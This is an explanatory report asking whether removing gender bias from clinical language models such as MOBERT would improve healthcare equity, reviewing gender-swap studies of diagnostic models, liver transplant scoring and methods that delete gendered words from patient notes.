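# Does removing gender bias from clinical language models improve healthcare equity?

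## The claim and the steps it depends on

Language models are computer programs that learn patterns of language from very large collections of text. Their medical uses include suggesting diagnoses and finding research papers. Because people wrote the text, the models also pick up people's assumptions about women and men, and researchers call the result gender bias. Debiasing is any change to a model's training text, the model itself, its instructions or its output that aims to reduce this bias. One hope behind this work is that a less biased model will make healthcare fairer.

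Schaefer and Roberts (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, built MOBERT, a biomedical model trained on abstracts with gender-neutral pronouns for doctors, nurses and other workers. Their experiments tested only which pronouns the model predicts. As future work, they proposed using the model in diagnostic models and literature-retrieval systems to see whether healthcare equity improves, and running user studies with medical professionals.

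No published study appears to have taken up the proposal. Later audits include *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which compared models from five companies on 9,346 pairs of emergency cases that differed only in the patient's gender and name. The cases came from records of past visits, so the audit can show how the models rank patients' urgency but not what a triage nurse would have done with the answer. Evidence on the whole question has to come from separate studies of each step.

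### How the models work and what they would do

A language model represents each word or passage as an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers. Words that occur in similar sentences get similar embeddings. This is useful because "angina" lands near "chest pain" without anyone having to write a rule, but it also carries over stereotypes. Schaefer and Roberts recount a 2016 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that embeddings tied "programmer" more closely to men than to women. Older systems gave each word one fixed embedding, while newer ones compute it from the surrounding sentence. In newer systems, "cold" therefore has different embeddings in "cold hands" and "caught a cold".

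BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, is one of the newer models. It learns by masked-word prediction. The training software hides some of the words in a passage, the model predicts them from the text on both sides, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word more probable next time. Researchers use the same task to test for stereotypes. Schaefer and Roberts, for instance, hid the pronoun in a sentence from a 1981 abstract about the moral principles behind a doctor's work. PubMedBERT, a BERT-type model trained on biomedical abstracts, filled the gap with "his", and MOBERT filled it with "their". The test shows which word a model assigns the highest probability in that gap, and it involves no patient or diagnosis.

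A chat model, such as Meta's Llama or the models behind ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and further training teaches it to follow instructions in ordinary language. Schaefer and Roberts used Llama as a tool, giving it an abstract with a marked pronoun and telling it to answer only with the noun that the pronoun referred to. A BERT-type model instead returns probabilities or embeddings, and developers add a component to make these usable, such as a classifier that sorts clinical notes by likely diagnosis. Evidence about one type applies only loosely to the other, which matters because MOBERT is a BERT-type model and many of the tools that clinicians now encounter are chat models.

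The question covers two uses of clinical language models, decision support and literature search. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice or warnings about a particular patient. For example, a system might read a triage note and some blood results and return a ranked list of diagnoses. In literature search, a clinician types a question, and the system computes an embedding for it and ranks abstracts with similar embeddings first. Bias would work differently in the two uses. A diagnostic tool usually receives the patient's sex as part of its input, but a search may not involve a particular patient at all, so any harm would come from the clinician not seeing certain studies.

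### Sex, gender and fair treatment

Medical writing often mixes up sex and gender. The World Health Organization's explainer *Gender and health* (2021) defines sex as biological attributes such as chromosomes, hormones and reproductive anatomy, and gender as the norms, roles and relations that a society attaches to women and men. A person's gender identity may or may not match the sex recorded at birth. In *Literature review to inform strategies to address sex and gender bias*, Kirkman, Honda and colleagues (2024) reviewed 80 Australian clinical guidelines and found 34 that used "gender" to mean sex. Only 4 defined the words to any extent.

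The distinction between sex and gender has practical consequences. When the US organ transplant network added sex to its liver score in 2023, it replaced its "Gender" field with "Birth sex" and added a separate entry for the sex to use in the calculation, as Duong, Huynh and colleagues describe in *Reply* (2026). Training text for language models contains the same confusion, and an experimenter who changes "he" to "she" in a case changes a word that could refer to either sex or gender.

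Equality and equity also differ. Kirkman and colleagues define gender equality as women and men taking part as equals and having equal value, and gender equity as fair treatment according to need. WHO's *Health equity* defines equity as "the absence of unfair, avoidable or remediable differences among groups of people". Healthcare equity applies this definition to care and its results. Some differences are consistent with equity. For example, women die of ovarian cancer and men do not, but nobody has treated either group unfairly. Treating everyone identically can be inequitable when their needs differ.

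Liver transplantation is a well-documented case of that failure. In 2002 the United States began ranking waiting-list patients by MELD, a score that uses laboratory tests to predict death within three months. One test measures creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Women have less muscle on average, so they have less creatinine and get fewer points from it. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* treats this as the main source of their disadvantage. The formula was the same for everyone, but it underrated women's risk by up to 2.4 points. Germany also adopted the score, and women's share of transplants there fell from 34.4% to 31.1%, according to *Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation*, although they made up about 40% of the patients waiting at the end of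 each year.

In July 2023 the US network switched to a version that, among other changes, adds 1.33 points for every female patient. How much this helped is disputed. *Updated Model Reduces Liver Transplant Disparities for Women*, from the American association of liver specialists (AASLD), reports that the share of women who died or became too sick for a transplant within 90 days fell from 14.4% before the change to 9.1% after it. For men it fell from 9.9% to 7.7%, partly because new technology had made more livers available, which presumably helped women as well.

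Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion based on survival at 180 days. Before the change, survival was 92.94% for women and 93.89% for men; afterwards it was 92.26% and 92.77%. The raw gap shrank from 0.95 to 0.51 of a percentage point because men's survival fell further than women's, and a shift that small is well within the uncertainty of the estimates.

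*Medical student perceptions of gender and pain* calls the two errors gender stereotyping and gender blindness. Gender stereotyping is treating patients differently because of their gender without a clinical reason. Gender blindness is overlooking differences that matter clinically, as the old liver score did. A debiasing method that erased all information about sex from a medical model would guard against stereotyping but make gender blindness more likely.

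### The gaps that better models might narrow

An outcome gap is the difference between women and men in a stated result, such as correct diagnosis, treatment received or death within a year. Some of the best-known figures are for heart attacks. *Impact of initial hospital diagnosis on mortality for acute myocardial infarction* (Wu, Gale, Hall and seven co-authors, 2018) used the national heart attack register for England and Wales, with about 564,000 patients from 2004 to 2013. In 168,534 of them, or 29.9%, the first diagnosis differed from the final one. According to the University of Leeds' announcement of the study, *Heart attacks in women more likely to be missed*, women had a 59% greater chance than men of a wrong first diagnosis when a main artery was completely blocked (a STEMI), and a 41% greater chance when the blockage was partial (an NSTEMI).

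Those percentages are relative, and the count of wrong diagnoses includes patients whose doctors recognised a heart attack but named the wrong type. *Challenges and Burdens in the Coronary Artery Disease Care Pathway* cites smaller figures from a narrower count: acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks, was misdiagnosed in 5% of women and 3% of men. The register data are also more than a decade old, and the definition of a heart attack is changing. Nautilus' *New Heart Attack Definitions Could Lead to Better Care for Women* (2026) reports on new definitions that may help women, whose heart attacks more often have uncommon causes.

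*Sex bias in pain management decisions* (2024) analyzed 21,851 discharge notes from emergency departments in two countries. Doctors of both sexes prescribed pain relief less often to female patients than to male patients, even after adjustment for reported pain. Nurses were 10% less likely to record a pain score for female patients, who also spent 30 minutes longer in the department. In an accompanying experiment with written cases, 109 nurses judged women's pain to be less intense than men's. *Time to Analgesia Provision for Abdominal Pain Presentations in the Emergency Department* found that female patients waited a median of 16 minutes longer for their first dose of pain relief. The pattern is common but not universal. *The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia* notes that some emergency department studies found no difference, or more pain relief for women.

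A language model can affect only part of any such gap. A missed heart attack may result from symptoms that really were harder to interpret, a blood test threshold set at the wrong level, a delay in seeking help, or a clinician's assumptions about who has heart attacks. Changing a model's associations could plausibly affect the last of these. But the pain figures suggest one way a gap in care can get into a model. If nurses record women's pain less often, a model trained on their notes has less information about that pain.

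### Six premises

For debiasing to improve healthcare equity, all of the following have to be true:

1. The model has a gender bias that can disadvantage patients.
2. Debiasing removes that bias and keeps the information about sex that clinicians need.
3. The system's diagnoses or search results become fairer.
4. Clinicians' decisions change accordingly.
5. Patients do better.
6. The outcome gap narrows.

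Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next, and a failure at any step blocks the effect. One of the last two steps can succeed while the other fails, as in the liver figures, where the survival gap narrowed slightly while survival got worse for both sexes. Premise 6 can also be reached without a debiased model. The liver network tried to narrow its gap by rewriting a formula, not by changing a language model. If a hospital installed a debiased system and its outcome gap then narrowed, someone would still have to show that the debiasing was the cause.

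A hypothetical case helps show the weak points. Ruth, 62, comes to an emergency department with nausea, breathlessness and vague chest tightness. She is having an NSTEMI, a type of heart attack. The hospital's decision-support system uses a language model to read the triage note and list likely diagnoses.

The claim assumes that the model's gender bias harms patients, which may not be true. Suppose the model predicts "he" for surgeons and "she" for nurses, but ranks Ruth's possible diagnoses exactly as it would for a man with the same note. That bias does her no harm. If her heart attack goes unnoticed, the cause is something else, perhaps a misread heart tracing, which debiasing the model would not fix.

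Now suppose the model does rate a heart attack as less likely in women. Debiasing can fail to correct this if it changes only the pronouns of doctors and nurses, as Schaefer and Roberts did, deliberately leaving patients' pronouns unchanged. A broader method might remove the bias but also remove the information that Ruth is a woman. That information matters if her troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, is above the threshold for women but below the one for men. *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women* found that using a single threshold may miss heart attacks in women.

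Even a well-debiased model depends on the note it receives. If the triage nurse wrote "anxious, indigestion" and left the pain score blank, the model may still list reflux first because the note was already skewed. Similarly, a debiased search tool can rank papers better but still return little evidence about women, because researchers enrolled few of them in studies.

The system can correctly list a heart attack first without changing the doctor's decision. The doctor may have already settled on anxiety and dismiss the suggestion. Or the doctor may have ordered a troponin test ten minutes earlier, and would have made the diagnosis anyway. Ruth fares very differently in these two cases, but the software didn't cause the difference.

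If the advice does change the diagnosis, the benefit depends on what the doctor would otherwise have written. Wu and colleagues found that NSTEMI patients first diagnosed with "chest pain of uncertain cause" lived about as long, after adjustment, as those first diagnosed correctly. For patients with other wrong diagnoses, time to death was 14% shorter. So Ruth might gain little if the advice corrects "uncertain chest pain" but a good deal if it corrects "reflux", provided that the hospital can then give her the right treatment.

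Finally, even if Ruth gets prompt treatment and recovers, the gap between women and men may not narrow. Suppose the same system also catches a heart attack in the man in the next bay, whose symptoms looked like indigestion too. Both patients are better off, but the gap stays the same. For it to narrow, the system would have to prevent more harm among women than among men, in enough patients for the difference to show up in the figures.

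## What counts as gender bias in a medical language model

Debiasing can help patients only if the model has a gender bias that can disadvantage them. In *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies published up to July 2024 and found that 15 of the 16 that looked for gender bias reported it. But those studies looked for very different things, some of which did not involve patients. One found that GPT-3.5 used more assertive language in recommendation letters for men, and another found that Spanish language models tended to describe women by their bodies and men by their behaviour. Omar and colleagues also warn that researchers publish negative results less often, which would inflate the count.

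In medical work, "gender bias" covers at least three problems: stereotypes about occupations, gaps in knowledge about women, and different answers for patients whose cases differ only in gender. A model can have any one of these without the others, so each needs its own test.

### Occupational stereotypes and gaps in knowledge

MOBERT's developers aimed to remove the stereotype in which the surgeon is "he" and the nurse is "she". Researchers usually detect this stereotype with an intrinsic measure, a bias score computed from the model's embeddings or word probabilities without testing the model on a practical task.

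Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, ran this kind of test on social details such as job, marital status and smoking, taken from 958 French hospital records with the gendered wording removed. Nine open models rated each patient from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 for "uncertain". Most models leaned towards "male" for manual workers and "female" for homemakers. Three models with extra medical training were slightly more biased than the general models they came from.

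It is less clear how this would hurt anyone, since a model seldom has to infer a patient's sex. Ngo and colleagues show one worrying case, in which a model suggested a menstrual problem for a patient recorded as male, but one example doesn't show how often such errors happen.

Gaps in a model's knowledge can also disadvantage women. Trials of heart treatments have long enrolled fewer women than men, and *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* (Krieger, Hameed and colleagues, 2025) points to the same shortage in the heart literature and clinical datasets. A model trained on such text learns from more descriptions of men's heart attacks than of women's. It may then do worse on women's symptoms even if the words "man" and "woman" don't affect its answers. To find this problem, researchers have to measure the model's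 accuracy on real cases from women, since changing pronouns will not reveal it.

### When the answer should differ

The remaining problem, different answers for otherwise identical patients, sounds like the clearest case of unfairness. Sometimes it is good medicine.

If a 27-year-old female patient has sudden pain low in the abdomen, the list of possible diagnoses should include ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo implants outside the womb, usually in a fallopian tube. This can cause fatal bleeding, so a doctor would normally order a pregnancy test straight away. A male patient with the same pain doesn't need that test, but his doctor should consider a twisted testicle, which can also cause abdominal pain. A model that gave both patients the same list would be dangerous for at least one of them.

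Even here, the word "male" or "female" in a patient's record can mislead, because whether the patient could be pregnant depends on anatomy. A transgender man recorded as "male" may need a pregnancy test too.

Chest pain is a harder case because women and men can have the same disease at different rates. Suppose that, among 55-year-olds with identical notes, 12% of the men and 8% of the women are having a heart attack (these figures are invented). A model that gave those probabilities would correctly rate a heart attack as less likely in a woman. But if the hospital runs a troponin test on everyone with a risk above 2%, she should get the test just as a man would. If the model put her risk at 1%, she would miss a test she needed.

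Real rates are an imperfect standard because the 8% would have to come from past diagnoses. Data from the English and Welsh heart attack register suggest that doctors were more likely to get the first diagnosis wrong for women than for men. If some of those errors were never discovered, the recorded rate for women is too low, and a model that matches it will repeat the error.

### The gender-swap test

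Most research on unequal answers uses a gender-swap test, which gives a model the same case twice with only the patient's gender changed. A good version goes like this:

1. Choose cases in which the patient's sex should not affect the answer. Researchers usually drop any that mention pregnancy, prostate disease and the like.
2. Make two versions of each case. "Mrs Smith" becomes "Mr Smith", "she" becomes "he", and everything else stays the same.
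3. Run each version many times. Chat models choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese models, researchers ran each prompt 25 times.
4. Measure how far the answers for the woman differ from the answers for the man.
5. Measure how far repeated answers for the same version differ from each other, and subtract or otherwise allow for that variation.
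6. Check the answers against a clinical reference, such as the diagnosis the patient eventually received.

The principle behind the test is counterfactual fairness. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, uses a definition that, in simplified form, requires this to hold for every possible answer:

P(answer | patient is a woman, all else equal) = P(answer | patient is a man, all else equal)

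Both sides are probabilities, so a single pair of different answers doesn't show that a model is unfair under this definition, just as two different rolls don't show that two dice have different weights. The repeated runs in steps 3 and 5 are therefore very important, but several of the studies below skip step 5.

A gender-swap test detects gender stereotyping of patients, but it also favors models that ignore gender, and running it more times does not fix this. The old American liver score would have passed because its formula ignored sex, while the corrected version, which accounts for sex, would fail.

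Limiting the test to cases where sex should not matter excludes many of the cases where mistakes about sex would do the most harm, such as ectopic pregnancy. If the original note is already skewed, for example because a nurse left a woman's pain score blank, both versions of the note contain the same flaw and the test may not detect it.

### How often diagnoses change

Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 new cases across 44 specialties for *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*. The findings in each case should lead to the same first diagnostic steps in both sexes. The researchers made a male and a female version of each case and had GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model list the five most likely diagnoses, ten times for each version. They then merged each set of ten lists into one by taking the five diagnoses with the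 best median ranks.

At a temperature of 0.5 (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), the merged male and female lists contained different diagnoses in 58% of cases for Gemini and DeepSeek, 66% for Claude and 78% for GPT-4o mini.

A "different" list could differ by only one item, however. The researchers measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of diagnoses that appear on both lists by the number that appear on either. Imagine these two lists for a patient with chest tightness:

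- **Male version:** heart attack, unstable angina, pulmonary embolism, reflux, pneumonia
- **Female version:** heart attack, unstable angina, pulmonary embolism, reflux, panic attack

Four diagnoses appear on both lists and six appear in total, so the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. (The paper's worked example gives 4/5, or 0.80, which is impossible with two lists of five.) With three shared diagnoses, the overlap would be 3/7, or 0.43.

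Average Jaccard similarity at temperature 0.5 ranged from 0.66 for GPT-4o mini to 0.78 for Gemini. Excluding the pairs that matched completely, the averages were between about 0.55 and 0.62, so the remaining pairs typically differed by one or two diagnoses out of five. The score does not depend on which diagnosis changed, so losing "heart attack" from the top of the list lowers it as much as losing "pneumonia" from the bottom.

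The bigger problem is that Tsintsiper and colleagues report no comparison between two batches of runs for the same sex, so nobody can tell how many lists would have differed by chance. Their figures suggest the number could be large. GPT-4o mini gave the two patients different diagnoses in 62% of cases at a temperature of 0.2 and 90% at 1.0. The difference between the patients was the same at both settings, so the extra randomness presumably caused most of the rise. Some of the 62% may be random too, especially in fourth and fifth place, where several diagnoses may be almost equally plausible.

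The cases also had no reference diagnosis. If a panic attack replaces pneumonia on a woman's list, the change might reflect a stereotype or be a harmless swap between two unlikely diagnoses. The study gives good reason to suspect that sex affects these models' lists, but it can't show how much, or whether the lists for women are worse.

### Whether women get worse answers

Krieger and colleagues ran a smaller but more informative test. They took 50 consecutive notes about heart and blood-vessel patients from a large American hospital database and changed only the gender. GPT-4o listed ten possible diagnoses for each version, 100 times, and the researchers checked where the patient's actual discharge diagnosis ranked. Unlike the study of 50 invented cases, this test had a reference answer and enough repeated runs to distinguish the effect of changing the gender from ordinary variation.

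There was no significant difference in 39 of the 50 cases. The correct diagnosis ranked lower for the female version in eight cases and for the male version in three. With so few cases, this is weak evidence of a general disadvantage for women. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time.

Most of the differences were also small. With 100 runs per version, even a trivial shift can be statistically significant. These are some of the average positions, where a lower number is better:

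| Discharge diagnosis | Female version | Male version |
|---|---|---|
| Abdominal aortic aneurysm | 9.11 | 6.23 |
| Heart attack with a complete blockage (STEMI) | 2.75 | 2.02 |
| Heart attack with a partial blockage (NSTEMI) | 10.91 | 10.47 |
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Pulmonary embolism (one of two cases) | 1.42 | 1.98 |

For atrial fibrillation, GPT-4o nearly always put the right answer first for both sexes. For the NSTEMI, the right answer's average rank was close to 11 on a list of ten, which implies that the model usually left it out and would have been little help to a patient like Ruth of either sex.

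The aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery, shows the largest gap but is the hardest to interpret. It is several times more common in men, so even a model with no prejudice might reasonably rank it lower for a woman. The discharge diagnosis shows that the lower ranking was wrong for this patient, but the ranking may still have been reasonable given the note.

The results for anxiety are harder to explain away. In four of the 11 cases with a significant difference, GPT-4o ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher for the female version. In the atrial fibrillation case, the diagnosis had an average position of 6.48 for the woman and 8.06 for the man. Anxiety disorders are more common in women, which might account for some of this, but doctors have also often mistaken women's heart symptoms for anxiety. Krieger and colleagues describe their results as hypothesis-generating and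 note that they did not measure whether shifts of this size would delay care.

### Models and doctors on the same cases

It also helps to know how much doctors' answers change. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave cases to ten physicians and five models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1-32B, MedGemma-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B. They asked whether each patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician in person, and needed a test, referral or other resource. The reference answer was the majority answer from three physicians who read the original version of the case.

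When the patient's gender was changed, GPT-4o's accuracy in judging whether the patient needed to be seen fell from 96.4% to 89.6%, while the doctors' fell from 94.0% to 91.7%. Llama's accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points, Qwen's by 13.6 and DeepSeek's by 23.2.

Changing the gender may have made a real difference to some of the cases, so the researchers also analyzed only those in which the doctors' majority answer stayed the same. In these cases, GPT-4o's drop shrank to 3 points, but DeepSeek's was still 23. The doctors' majority answer changed in roughly 10% to 23% of cases, depending on the question and the type of gender rewrite. Different doctors read each version, so ordinary disagreement may explain much of that change.

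A fall in accuracy after the gender swap does not by itself show a disadvantage for women, because the swap turned women into men as well as men into women. DeepSeek did just as badly when the researchers removed gender altogether, which suggests that rewriting the text lowered its accuracy regardless of how gender was changed. GPT-4o produced the rewritten versions with instructions to change nothing else, but it may have made small accidental edits that contributed to the fall.

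The researchers looked for a disadvantage by comparing patients who were originally female with those who were originally male. Most gaps were small enough to be chance. The clearest exception was MedGemma, Google's medical model, which was 8.5 points less accurate at judging whether the originally female patients needed to be seen. This looks like a bias that would matter in a clinic.

But the gap was still 5.5 points after the swap, when those same patients appeared as men. If the word "woman" had caused the problem, the gap should have reversed. A little algebra separates the two influences. Let *c* be the effect of the cases themselves and *g* the effect of presenting a patient as female. Before the swap the two add together, and afterwards the label works in the opposite direction:

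*c* + *g* = −8.5

*c* − *g* = −5.5

This gives *c* = −7.0 and *g* = −1.5. By this rough estimate, nearly all of the gap came from the cases, and the effect of the label was too small to distinguish from zero. MedGemma may have been weaker on the kinds of problems that women in the dataset had. Such a gap in knowledge could still harm women, but changing how the model responds to gendered words would not close it.

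The researchers decided each answer by majority across three runs, which reduces random variation, but they did not report how often runs of the same version disagreed.

### How models describe patients

A model can affect care without suggesting a diagnosis. Rickman tested models from Google and Meta that summarise records for social workers, who may use the summaries to decide how much help an older person needs. The test used male and female versions of 617 real records from a London council.

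Google's Gemma 7B summarised the two versions differently. Its summaries used about 5% more words about physical health for men than for women, and 8% more about mental health. They also described men's difficulties more directly. In one pair, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" and the woman had "subsequent health complications". In another pair, the man had a "complex medical history", while the woman's summary introduced her as an old lady living alone in a town house.

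Meta's Llama 3 8B showed no significant differences on any of the measures. However, Llama 3 had cleaned up the original records and written the swapped versions, so it was summarising its own wording, which may have made the task easier. Still, the contrast with Gemma suggests that an organisation could sometimes avoid a bias by choosing another model instead of debiasing one.

Random variation is an unlikely explanation for Gemma's results. Rickman produced six summaries of each version at different maximum lengths, tested for differences across all the records and found a similar pattern in about 400 artificial records. The original record also served as a reference. A search of the summaries from all the models found only 18 invented medical conditions, so the gaps came mainly from leaving out women's problems. The study could not show whether a social worker who read the vaguer summary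 would offer a woman less care.

### When the model supplies the patient

Some tests of gender bias have the model decide the patient's sex. Krieger and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write 1,000 short heart attack cases, and 927 of the patients were men, compared with about 61% in American statistics. Tsintsiper and colleagues removed all signs of sex from their cases and told the models to answer "male" or "female". Every model labelled every cardiology patient male and every psychiatry patient female.

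*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, published by Docking, Li and colleagues in May 2026, tested whether newer models do better. The researchers had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, produce 36,000 cases covering 18 conditions. The share of women differed from the American figures by more than 20 percentage points in 10 conditions for o3-mini and 12 for DeepSeek-R1. Earlier research had found 12 for GPT-4, so the extra reasoning brought little or no improvement.

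These results show that models exaggerate real differences between the sexes, but not necessarily that they misestimate how common a disease is in women. If 61% of heart attack patients are men, a model that always picks the more typical sex will produce 1,000 men out of 1,000. Forcing a choice between "male" and "female" has the same weakness. When Tsintsiper and colleagues allowed the models to abstain, GPT-4o mini did so every time, and Claude did so in 84% of cases. The figures for single specialties are also unreliable, because 50 cases spread over 44 specialties leave most with only one or two.

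The exaggeration would matter if a medical school taught with the cases, because students would see too few women with heart disease. In decision support, though, the patient already exists and her record normally gives her sex, so how a model invents patients is at best indirect evidence of how it would diagnose a real one.

### What a difference in answers proves

The largest study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, collected more than 1.7 million answers from nine models, including GPT-4o, on 1,000 emergency cases, according to UCSF CODEX's summary, *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that each case came in 32 versions with the same clinical details, and that the differences in the answers held up after correction for the number of comparisons. These differences did not match what doctors would recommend.

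But the main results are mostly about other groups. For example, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients, and advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. The study is strong evidence that social labels can change medical advice, but its 1.7 million answers don't measure the gap between women and men.

How to interpret a difference in the other studies depends largely on whether the researchers accounted for variation between runs and whether they had a standard to judge the answers against.

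| Study | Models tested | Check on random variation | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsintsiper and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek chat | Merged ten runs, with no same-sex comparison | None |
| Krieger and colleagues, swap test | GPT-4o | Compared 100 runs of each version | Discharge diagnosis |
| Rickman | Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B, and the older T5 and BART | Tested for differences across 617 pairs, with six summaries per version | Original care record |
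| Docking and colleagues | o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 1,000 cases per condition from each model; no gender swap | US disease statistics |
| Gourabathina and colleagues | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1-32B, MedGemma-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B | Majority of three runs, with no same-version comparison | Majority of three physicians |

A difference that passes both checks may still be justified. A reliable difference that makes the answer less accurate for women is good evidence of harmful bias, but a model can also be less accurate for one woman because it correctly used an average that did not fit her. Telling these cases apart requires a larger set of cases, with enough women who have each disease.

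Every model in the table dates from the middle of 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released much more capable ones. The newer models may have less gender bias, but the results so far give no reason to assume so. The heart patients GPT-4o invented were less skewed than GPT-4's, but the reasoning models showed no clear improvement. Harmful gender bias therefore has to be assessed for a particular version of a model doing a particular job. The evidence of such bias is fairly good for Gemma 7B's care summaries and suggestive for some of GPT-4o's heart diagnoses. A hospital that wanted to debias its own system would first have to test it on the kinds of patients it treats to find out whether there was any harmful bias to remove.

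## What debiasing does to a model

Premise 2 requires debiasing to remove a harmful bias while keeping the information about sex that clinicians need. Some researchers remove gendered language from a model's training text or its embeddings. Others leave gender in and try to improve what the model learns about women. Both groups describe the result as a less biased model, although a method that achieves one aim may do nothing for the other.

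### Neutral pronouns for doctors and nurses

MOBERT comes from the effort to remove gendered language. Schaefer and Roberts edited the training text before the model learned from it, in four steps:

1. A program searches the abstracts for gendered pronouns such as "him", "her" and "himself".
2. Llama 3.1 405B works out whom each pronoun refers to, such as "the surgeon".
3. Llama sorts that person into a category: patient or trial participant, occupation, named individual, author of the abstract, animal or other.
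4. If the category is "occupation", a program replaces the pronoun with "they", "them" or "their". It leaves every other pronoun alone.

The pipeline changed "his" to "their" in a 1968 abstract that described a surgeon who did not want to spend "most of his time" on abortions. It left "Dr. Mora and his staff" unchanged because Dr. Mora is a named person.

Schaefer and Roberts left patients' pronouns unchanged because diseases such as prostate and ovarian cancer depend on sex, and neutral wording could hamper a model's medical reasoning. The labels in step 3 therefore have to be reliable, and they mostly were. The published rates imply that, of 250 pronouns also labelled by hand, Llama called 95 occupational and was right about 94. It was worse at recognising patients, as 11 of the 37 pronouns it assigned to them belonged to someone else. Those errors do little harm here because the program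 only leaves the mislabelled pronouns unchanged.

The researchers ran the pipeline on 379,000 abstracts from 1965 to 1980, and it changed 1,400 of them, or about 0.4%. They then trained two BERT models, MOBERT on the edited collection and 1965BERT on the original one. The edits are the only planned difference between the two models.

The test used 50 sentences from later abstracts, ten each about a physician, surgeon, doctor, practitioner and nurse. Each model had to choose the masculine, feminine or neutral form of the hidden pronoun.

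| Model | Training text | Neutral pronoun chosen |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | General English | 40% |
| PubMedBERT | PubMed abstracts, unedited | 20% |
| 1965BERT | 379,000 old abstracts, unedited | 4% |
| MOBERT | The same abstracts, 1,400 of them edited | 70% |

Editing only 0.4% of the abstracts moved the result from 4% to 70%, probably because very few abstracts refer to a person by both an occupation and a pronoun. The 1,400 edited abstracts presumably contained most of the examples from which a model could learn which pronoun goes with "surgeon".

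With only 50 sentences, the true rate for MOBERT could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. The average also hides large differences between occupations. MOBERT chose the neutral pronoun every time for "physician" and "surgeon", in 70% of sentences for "doctor", 60% for "practitioner" and just 30% for "nurse". (These add up to 36 sentences out of 50, or 72%, slightly more than the overall figure.)

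Schaefer and Roberts connect this pattern with how often each word appeared in the edited abstracts, which ranged from 298 times for "physician" to 64 for "nurse". Frequency can't easily explain the low rate for nurses, though, because "practitioner" appeared only 68 times and did twice as well. Perhaps "nurse" was more strongly associated with "she" in the old abstracts, or the difference may be chance, since it amounts to three sentences. The model still gave nurses a gendered pronoun in seven cases out of ten, a poor result for one half of the stereotype the project set out to remove.

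MOBERT can address only one of the three kinds of bias described earlier, stereotypes about occupations. Schaefer and Roberts suggest that this could matter beyond the model, because gendered professional writing may help keep women out of male-dominated fields and neutral writing could help break that cycle. Patients might eventually benefit from a more mixed medical workforce, but this would take years because it depends on changes in people's careers.

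### Deleting gender from patients' notes

Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, targeted the words that MOBERT's developers had protected. They worked mainly with MIMIC-III, a public database of 46,520 intensive care patients at an American hospital, which records each patient's sex. They derived their list of gendered words from the patients' notes rather than writing it themselves.

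Their method ranks every word by how often it appears in women's notes, ranks it again for men's notes, and compares the two ranks. With the setting they chose, a word's score is proportional to

|1/*r*<sub>w</sub><sup>1/3</sup> − 1/*r*<sub>m</sub><sup>1/3</sup>|<sup>3/4</sup>

where *r*<sub>w</sub> is the word's rank in the women's notes and *r*<sub>m</sub> its rank in the men's. The formula gives high scores to words that are common in one set and rare in the other. Here is how it works with some invented ranks:

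| Word | Rank in women's notes | Rank in men's notes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | 10 | 2,000 | 0.49 |
| hysterectomy | 1,500 | 40,000 | 0.12 |
| fever | 200 | 210 | 0.01 |

The researchers sorted the words by score and deleted them from the top until the deleted words made up 10% of the total score, then 20%, and so on. In MIMIC-III, the first 10% came to 268 words.

Pronouns topped the list, followed by words such as "husband" and "daughter", but it also contained medical terms. Flomax, a drug that men often take for prostate trouble, ranked 11th, and "hypothyroidism", an underactive thyroid, ranked 12th because it is more common in women. Even the lightest trimming would therefore have deleted a diagnosis from some patients' notes. A method that compares word counts can't distinguish a diagnosis the doctor needs to know about from a word like "husband".

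Minot and colleagues then trained BERT-type classifiers on the trimmed notes. One predicted the patient's sex, to measure how much of that information remained in the notes. Others identified the ten most common conditions in the database. The researchers scored them all with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guessing.

Before trimming, the sex classifier scored above 0.9. Removing the first 268 words lowered its score to about 0.2, and the score reached roughly zero when the deleted words made up nearly 80% of the total score. Light trimming barely affected the classifiers for medical conditions. For atrial fibrillation in men, for example, the score was 0.48 both before and after. When the deleted words made up 70% of the total score, the classifiers for most conditions had lost between 5% and 40% of their original score.

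The exception was urinary tract infection, where the classifier lost all its predictive power. Its score had been only about 0.2, so the loss was smaller than it sounds. But of all the conditions on the list, this is the one for which a doctor would most expect sex to be useful, because these infections are more common in women, largely for anatomical reasons. In this database, 61% of the patients who had one were female.

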